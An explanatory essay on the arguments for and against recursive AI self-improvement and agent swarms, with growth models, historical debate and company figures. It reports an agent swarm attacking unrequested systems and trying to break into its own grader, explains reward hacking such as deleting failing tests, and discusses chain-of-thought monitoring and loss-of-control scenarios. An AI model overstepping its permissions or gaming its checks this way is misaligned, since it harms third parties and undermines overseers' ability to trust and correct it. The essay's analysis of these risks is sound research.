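# Recursive self-improvement and agent swarms: why they alarm AI researchers, and how strong the arguments are

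## The two arguments and the terms they use

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. An agent swarm is a large group of AI agents (models that plan and use tools over many steps, with little human input) that share information and divide work toward a common goal. In 2026 both moved from speculation to the centre of the debate over AI safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Dario Amodei (2026) gave them as his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, so he was asking for limits on his own business as well as his rivals'.

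Amodei writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI plays a growing part in building the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, that process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason is an incident from the same summer. A swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked systems nobody had asked it to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the software that was grading its work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

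### Agents and how companies train them

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent is given a goal and works on it until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Both use the same sort of model, a large neural network that produces text, but in an agent some of that text serves as commands. The surrounding software runs each command and returns the output, which the model takes in before writing the next command. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes how the move from chatbots to agents changed work inside the company. From 2023 its staff pasted short snippets from a chatbot into their editors. From 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026 agents ran the code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents.

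A swarm is a larger version of that last arrangement, with more coordination between the agents. In the CBS News piece *What is an "AI swarm"*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, says that a swarm splits up the work, leaves notes for whichever agent comes next and tries another way in when one is blocked. A swarm can be harmless. For example, a hospital could use one to fetch patient records and coordinate admissions.

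Developers first train a model to predict enormous quantities of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, the attempts are scored, and training adjusts the network to make whatever led to high scores more likely. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes the variety behind many recent gains in mathematics and programming, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this variety, a program scores the attempts by checking whether a numerical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Salvaggio argues that skill at such tasks need not carry over to work that no program can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, partly agrees, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

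The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and a model can sometimes raise it without doing the job. Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the score is the share of tests that pass. Repairing the program raises the score, but so does deleting the tests that fail. Unless someone notices, training reinforces the deletion as readily as the repair. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task as intended. It is a simple case of misalignment, which means a model pursuing something other than what its developers or users intended. The swarm's attempt on its own grader looks like reward hacking on a larger scale. Pachocki describes a less obvious route to misalignment. If a model whose reasoning seems well-intentioned is trained hard enough to reach very difficult goals, it can learn to bend that reasoning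 toward whatever achieves them.

Researchers can sometimes catch this because current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Much of their ability on hard problems depends on that text. OpenAI tries to score only the outcome during training, not the reasoning. If training never penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, it gives the model no direct incentive to leave the intention out, and a monitor can look for it in the text. Pachocki calls this approach the company's primary bet for checking how its models behave, but he reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, partly because newer models can do much more without writing down any reasoning.

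### The arguments step by step

Amodei's essay is an appeal to the industry and leaves several steps implicit. With those filled in, the argument from self-improvement runs as follows.

1. AI systems can do AI research: write the code, design and run the experiments, and interpret what comes back.
2. When they do this work, AI improves faster than it would if people did the work alone.
3. The speed-up feeds itself. Better models do more research or better research, which brings the next models sooner.
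4. Oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, test and correct AI systems, does not speed up by as much.

The conclusion is that AI-driven research could lead to loss of control if companies let it run. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

Each premise can be false even if the earlier ones are true. AI might do research and speed it up, but give only a single boost that doesn't compound. Or the speed-up might compound while oversight keeps pace, since a machine that can do AI research can also do safety research, a hope OpenAI has expressed. The conclusion also requires misalignment, meaning that some of these systems act against people's wishes. Without it, rapid progress in systems that nobody fully understands is not a loss of control. The four premises don't include a claim about misalignment, but the argument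 from swarms does so explicitly.

1. Agents that work at the same time can organise themselves, exchanging messages and dividing tasks in ways no developer planned.
2. The organised group does things that its members, working singly, could not or would not do.
3. The aims the group pursues can be wrong, in the sense that no developer or user intended them.
4. With greater ability, the same behaviour would cause catastrophic damage.

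Here the conclusion is that a future swarm could be a catastrophe unless alignment or safeguards improve first.

Claims about what a single agent could not do and what it would not do need separate evidence. A thousand agents can search a thousand places at once because of their number and speed. But the number of agents doesn't show whether an agent that would have refused a task alone will do it as part of a group, which depends on its disposition. The step to catastrophe also assumes that misalignment stays roughly the same as ability grows. Amodei states this as a condition when he imagines a swarm with more capability and a similar level of misalignment. The condition may not hold. Pachocki describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though he adds that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

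The two arguments also depend on each other. Amodei's fear that a dangerous swarm could arrive within a year is based on the accelerating pace of AI development, so any reason to doubt the acceleration is also a reason to doubt his timeline, though not to doubt that such a swarm is possible.

### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

The self-improvement argument is much older than the systems it now concerns. The British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, made it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought this might bring Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

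The better-known version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote the passage without this proviso, which the premise about oversight puts in doubt. Good still supported building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

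Good's reasoning shows that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the gains would never stop, but their total would never exceed twice the first gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", addressed the size and speed of the gains in a series of blog posts in late 2008, debating the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

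Yudkowsky distinguished between two requests to a capable AI. If asked for a program that plays chess, the AI applies its skills to an outside problem. If asked for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it is working on something it uses itself. If it finds an improvement, it can install it, and the improved system then turns to the next problem. He compared this to investing in bonds. An investor who spends the interest each year collects money at a steady rate, so y = m·t, where y is the total received, t is time and m is the yearly payment. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, so dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the interest rate. Starting from one unit, the solution is the exponential curve y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky did not believe that equations this simple could describe a real self-improving AI. He used them to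 show why a trend from before an AI starts improving itself is a poor guide to what comes after.

A closed loop does not always explode. Yudkowsky's own examples of failure were a compiler and Eurisko. A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, gets one boost from rewriting itself and nothing afterwards. Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress. But Yudkowsky expected a loop either to stall like these or to explode, and thought only a very narrow range of conditions would produce gradual improvement. By exploding he meant jumping far beyond human ability in weeks or hours, though he later allowed that the argument would hold just as well if the jump took two years.

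Hanson had set out his doubts before Yudkowsky made this case. He opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff improve their tools, use the better tools to improve them further, and plan to emerge able to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of professionals, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. Later in the debate he also objected to Yudkowsky's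 mathematics. He argued that if a model includes only two quantities that speed each other up, its equations can run to infinity, whereas in real economies dozens of factors interact and usually produce steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop ran through human brains, which stayed the same. Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the dispute in terms of a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below. In the first man-made critical reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without that delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. For AI,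 k stands for the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence. Yudkowsky sketched a "fizzle" with k below one, a "combustion" with k slightly above it, and an "explosion" with k far above it and little delay. He attributed the combustion scenario to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Even in that scenario, the world economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.

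Much of the disagreement was about where improvements come from. Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insight, so one project could pull far ahead. Hanson thought minds were more like cities, which work because people have got many details right, and which nobody understands well enough to redesign all at once. Anthropic's account of its own work is closer to Hanson's view on this point. It says that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Yet Anthropic reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Hanson, because its agents now do this kind of patient work well. The need for a thousand small insights was an obstacle for Engelbart's team, but it is less of one for a company that can set a thousand agents to look for them, provided it has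 the computing power to run the experiments.

### One phrase with two meanings

Leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. Some use the term whenever AI contributes to improving AI models, while others use it only when AI does all the work itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback loop, deliberately uses the broad meaning. Its definition ranges from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

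In June 2026 Anthropic used the narrow meaning, an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company wrote that it had not reached that point, and that getting there was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, and for Anthropic's case he linked to the June report. Later that month Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, an explainer for the news site Axios, defined the term as AI building better versions of itself without human guidance, and wrote that it had not arrived. These statements can all be true, because Amodei's wording fits a process that has begun and the other two concern its end point.

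AI-assisted research is AI development in which models do much of the work while people set directions and judge results. In full recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems designs and builds the next without human involvement.

One of Anthropic's figures shows how easily a reader can confuse the broad and narrow meanings of recursive self-improvement. In May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but a reader who knows only the narrow sense could think that AI is building itself without people, or is four-fifths of the way there. The figure measures who wrote the code, and it could reach 100% with people still deciding on every project. Anthropic's staff still chose what to build, and the company reports that Claude lags well behind people in judging which goals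 are worth pursuing.

Other claims need the same careful reading. In September Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, where "led" meant completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models builds the next, then clarified that the process was not fully automated. The headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) matches the warning in the June report but omits that people currently choose the goals.

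People can also make the opposite mistake. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. He is right about AI-assisted research, and it is somewhat reassuring that its effects have been mild so far. But this is weak evidence about a loop with no people in it, which nobody has run yet.

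The two are far apart, and OpenAI's work falls between them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it wants an automated "researcher" that sets its own questions and runs experiments with less human input. Even that goal falls short of full recursive self-improvement, because it still involves some human input.

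The first three premises of the self-improvement argument do not require full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic considers a future in which efficiency gains compound while people keep setting directions and judging results. Removing those people would remove what may be the slowest step in the process, along with a check on the results. Evidence that AI writes code and runs experiments is therefore directly relevant to whether AI can do research and whether this speeds progress, but much less relevant to how close any company is to doing research without people.

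### What the "self" refers to

Salvaggio has a more basic objection to the phrase, asking what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Today's agents are many running copies of the same trained model. He argues that a loop that feeds on its own output without fresh variety behaves like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker. He quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment", and he doubts that such signals exist for every part of the work. As evidence, he cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The scientists who had submitted the papers graded the agents' attempts. The agents handled the engineering, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses and did not abandon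 approaches that had plainly failed.

The objection to the word "self" doesn't defeat the argument, which needs a succession of AI systems rather than a single self that persists. Each system builds the next, which is better at AI research than its builder. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts this as recursive self-improvement whether a system edits its own files or trains an entirely new model. Good also expected a succession, in which ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones on principles he did not try to guess. Yudkowsky's picture of an AI rewriting its own code was one version of the idea, but it fits current practice poorly. Pachocki describes modern systems as the product of one simple optimisation step, repeated on a vast amount of computing power, so a large improvement usually means training a new model.

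Salvaggio's point about signals still holds despite that answer. At each handover, there must be a way to establish that the new system is better than the old one at the things that matter. A timer can show whether a piece of code runs faster, but there is no equivalent yet for the choice of a research question, and people still make that judgement. How far AI systems can go in building better successors without people depends on how much of AI research can be checked as easily as code speed, and on whether models learn to judge research questions.

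## When AI research done by AI would speed itself up, and when it would slow down

If AI systems learn to do every part of AI research, including choosing the questions, progress could speed up or slow down, depending on which of two effects is larger. Better AI can do more research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. Economists have studied the same effects in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and much of the mathematical work on self-improving AI adapts a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

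### The growth model

The model tracks a single quantity, A, the efficiency of AI software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A so that it doubles when researchers can train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2, it estimates a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026.

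The growth rate of A depends on research effort, R, and on how far the software has already come:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort raises the growth rate. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. At lower values, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate from a given effort.

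If a fixed number of people do the research, any β above zero makes progress slow down. Companies have so far escaped this by hiring more researchers and buying more chips every year. With research fully automated, effort can grow without any hiring. The usual assumption is that software twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the formula gives

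growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each advance raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express the two as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, so r has much the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile.

If λ = 1 and r = 1.2, then β is about 0.83 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.17. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 12%, so the next doubling takes about 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the next ones take 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 and so on, and the total never exceeds about 9.2 units. If the first doubling took six months, A would go to infinity in about four and a half years.

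Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion in this mathematical sense, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. No real quantity does that, so r has to fall below 1 at some point, and how much progress comes before then matters a great deal. The acceleration in this example is gentle at first. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient, but the tenth doubling is less than three times as fast as the first.

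With r = 0.7, β is about 1.43, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before. Progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes more than 14 times as long as the first.

### When computing power is scarce

These calculations treat research as pure thought, but researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. That takes computing power, and better software doesn't create new chips. Suppose research effort, R, depends equally on labour and computing power, so that it is the square root of their product. If the stock of chips is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to A, effort grows only with the square root of A. With the same r of 1.2 that gave an explosion before, the growth rate is now proportional to A^(0.5−0.83), or A^(−0.33), so progress slows and each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate under these conditions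 only if r exceeded 2.

| Case (λ = 1) | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling, compared with the first | Time for ten doublings, in first-doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, effort grows in step with A | 0.89 | 0.35 | 6.3 |
| r = 0.7, effort grows in step with A | 1.35 | 14 | 53 |
| r = 1.2, half of effort depends on a fixed stock of computing power | 1.26 | 8 | 35 |

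Companies keep buying chips, so computing power also grows. If it grows at a steady rate in the last of these cases, the growth rate of A settles at 1.5 times that of computing power. With a constant number of human researchers, it would settle at 0.6 times. Automation would therefore permanently make software progress 2.5 times as fast, but the growth rate would not keep rising. That is a large change, and people could easily mistake its early years for the start of an explosion.

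Revenue could still restore the acceleration. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which help make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that it can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop alone is too weak. They expect it to work more slowly, because it depends on selling services and building data centres.

The square-root formula also generously assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If some step can't be replaced at all, the limit is stricter. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, gave the rule in the 1960s for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1−p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80% of the work instant. The other 20 days remain,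 so the project goes five times faster, which is the most that speeding up this 80% can achieve. If the 80% becomes only ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. Automating 95% of the work raises the cap to 20 times and automating 99% raises it to 100, so automating the last few tasks raises the cap far more than automating the first few.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project keeps the same mix of tasks. A laboratory with abundant AI labour could think for much longer about each experiment and run fewer of them, and people whose other duties AI had taken over could work on the remaining tasks. A cap on the speed-up calculated from the share of hours that AI can't yet take over is therefore too low. The time an experiment takes to run is harder to reduce.

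The cap also rises whenever AI learns to do another task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates such gains in capability from gains in efficiency. More capable AI raises the cap on research capacity but adds no researchers, whereas more efficient AI lets the same chips run more AI researchers, much as population growth adds people to an economy. The paper concludes that an acceleration can't last without efficiency gains. It also finds that tasks on which AI lags take up a growing share of the cost of research, until they set the overall pace.

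A similar problem can arise inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the computing power, making the first infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. Kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, can at most double in speed if they already run at 50% of what the chip allows. The likely result is what they call a growth spurt, in which progress is fast until the part AI can't improve limits it. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. That fits Salvaggio's doubt about research that no program can score.

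### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether r is above 1 is an empirical question, and we can estimate r from historical growth rates. If A has grown at a steady rate, the extra research effort each year must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues take the growth of A from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. They estimate that effort triples each year, based on staff numbers at leading companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold. With A and effort both tripling, and growth rates measured as logarithms, r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the line between speeding up and slowing down.

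The r of exactly 1 is misleadingly neat, because other estimates of progress give different values. Ho's tripling covers only pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training. For the same stage, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found gains of 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest, which would give an r of about 0.4 and 0.8 with the same tripling of effort. Estimates for the whole training process are higher. Parker Whitfill and colleagues put progress at 3.5-fold a year, which gives 1.1, and a 2026 estimate by Ho of tenfold a year gives 2.1. The range includes the values in both worked examples, so the published evidence is compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown.

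The effort side of the ratio is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower r. The method also relies on steady growth, so it will become less reliable if AI starts to change that growth rate.

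Gundlach's results raise a further difficulty, because many algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A technique that splits a model into specialised parts might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If past progress came from discoveries like this, it depended partly on the growth of training runs and would slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing. An r estimated from history would then be too high to apply to a software intelligence explosion, in which better software drives progress on a fixed stock of chips.

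Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has argued that such an explosion is a serious possibility. He accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. The scale of training changes little in that time, so its growth can't inflate the estimate by much. This reply works only if his guess is right, and he asks the companies to publish the data. Cunningham and colleagues mention another possible reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were preparing for large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have reason to look for other kinds.

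### Is the loop strong enough now?

Even if r is 1 or above, today's AI might not add enough to research for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two numbers that measure how much capability rises with software efficiency and how much research effort rises with capability. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of all three exceeds 1. In the worked examples above, the product of the two added numbers was 1 when research effort grew in step with A, and 0.5 when half of that effort depended on fixed computing power.

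To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the software's efficiency does the same. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, or about 15% more effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

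The evidence so far suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%.

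Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The figure also measures only the productivity of labour, which is one input to research. If labour accounted for 55% of effort and computing power for the rest, the gain would be about 5% per point.

But an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the return on the latest ones. If staff had made the whole fourfold gain over the last eight points, the recent return would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising but don't estimate how fast. The threshold also depends on r. If r were 2.1, as the highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, 7% a point would be enough, and the loop might already be sustaining itself.

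The calibration is therefore weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, and weaker evidence about 2027. Whitfill and Cunningham say much the same in a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI. They call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

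### How far labour can replace computing power

The worked example with fixed computing power used a weight of one half for labour, but nobody has measured the true weight well. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative price of labour and computing power. If companies shift strongly towards whichever input has become cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. The ideal test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.

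*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With a fixed stock of chips, r then has to exceed about 1.8 before progress accelerates, a little less than in the equal split. Tadepalli adds that when AI makes researchers more productive, each unit of computing power becomes more valuable to them, so the company has good reason to buy more. Labour and computing power then rise together, and an observer can easily credit AI with progress that also needed the extra chips.

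Some advocates of slowing AI down want to use this bottleneck in computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

The most useful evidence is probably inside the AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to thezvi's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottleneck or sharp diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks,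 which thezvi regrets. Outsiders can give METR's judgement some weight because its staff saw the data, but they can't check it.

Data might prove scarcer than chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, from better filtering of text to carefully built material for later training. Companies may be able to gain from better filtering only once. Material for later training looks easier to expand, and AI systems could help design it.

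### Algorithms and computing power in recent models

Anthropic has published evidence that most recent gains did not come from larger training runs. If they had, AI that improved algorithms would be working on a minor part of the problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), released in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives figures on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Pachocki that companies use this measure to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool, but it leaves out everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

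That omission is large. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, lists models' losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had losses of about 0.904 and 0.902 but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

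If the internal index has about the same scale as the public one, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, released about a year later, is equivalent to a roughly 30-fold increase in training computing power. A gain this large in a year makes the higher estimates of algorithmic progress, and so of r, more believable than those based on pretraining. But reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so better methods can't account for the whole gain. Some of it may also have been a one-off benefit from teaching models to reason at length.

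Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said these include models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind them. He thinks much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress could keep accelerating as AI does more of the work on them, even if training runs hardly grow.

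None of this removes the bottleneck, because discovering a method can take a lot of computing power even if using it takes little. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and to training that didn't directly produce a released model. McCandlish still regards computing power as basic to AI research. Kaplan's figures show that software has plenty of room to improve without larger training runs, but not that AI could find those improvements with a fixed budget for experiments.

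### Naam's case against an explosion, and the replies

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in the much-discussed *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that he could be the next to do so.

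Naam draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model but finds a much larger shortfall. In their estimate, the loop would need to be less than twice as strong to go from 9% a point to the 15% needed. If their other values hold, Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times means that each point adds only about 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, research would become only about 1.3 to 1.6 times more productive. The dispute is therefore largely about how much AI helps with research as a whole, rather than how much faster engineers feel they are working.

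His other arguments vary in strength. He points out that ideas get harder to find, and that merely keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a summary of the debate by the economics blogger Noah Smith, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But ideas get harder to find (β is above zero) in every example in this section, including the one that explodes. Rising difficulty rules out an explosion only if it outweighs the extra research that better AI supplies, and r measures that balance. The argument is stronger when applied to chips and money, because automated researchers don't produce those directly.

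Naam also argues, from OpenAI's data, that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Amdahl's law also caps the speedup here, but the cap rises as AI improves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose reply Smith also summarises, thinks it could rise suddenly. In 2023 models struggled to add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 they were solving famous open problems in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research is surprisingly similar, since much of it consists of persistently pursuing gains that nobody else has had time for.

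The comparison is persuasive for optimisation problems with a clear score. It is less persuasive for research that depends on large experiments, which has to wait for training runs in a way that a proof does not. Easy gains also run out. Cunningham and Manish Shetty have built what they call an apple-picking model of AI research, in which automated work on an algorithm soon meets diminishing returns. If they are right, Patel's persistent researchers would speed up progress for a while and then slow down, unless they also learned to find the harder improvements.

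Smith takes no position on the outcome and doubts that it matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most respects before long either way. But it does matter for the argument about loss of control, which depends on whether oversight can keep up. A few extra years would give people more time to improve oversight.

Naam's claim that there is no sign of acceleration has held up worst. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, so a new training method could explain it without any feedback loop. More striking data came out after Naam wrote. *Interpreting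 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models that were tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way to express loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

Larger training runs, better algorithms found by people and better algorithms found by AI could all make the curve steeper, so the steepening alone doesn't show which was the cause. The evidence from Anthropic has the same problem. METR credits AI with most of a recent speed-up, while Tadepalli, after allowing for extra computing power, credits it with less than half.

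## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself depends on how much today's AI adds to research. The many figures companies have published on this measure different things. The share of code that AI writes shows how coding is split between AI and people. Uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The growth model uses the speed-up of research as a whole, which is usually smaller than uplift because experiments still take time and computing power. For example, in a company where AI writes nearly all the code, researchers might get twice as much done while the models improve only 1.5 times as fast.

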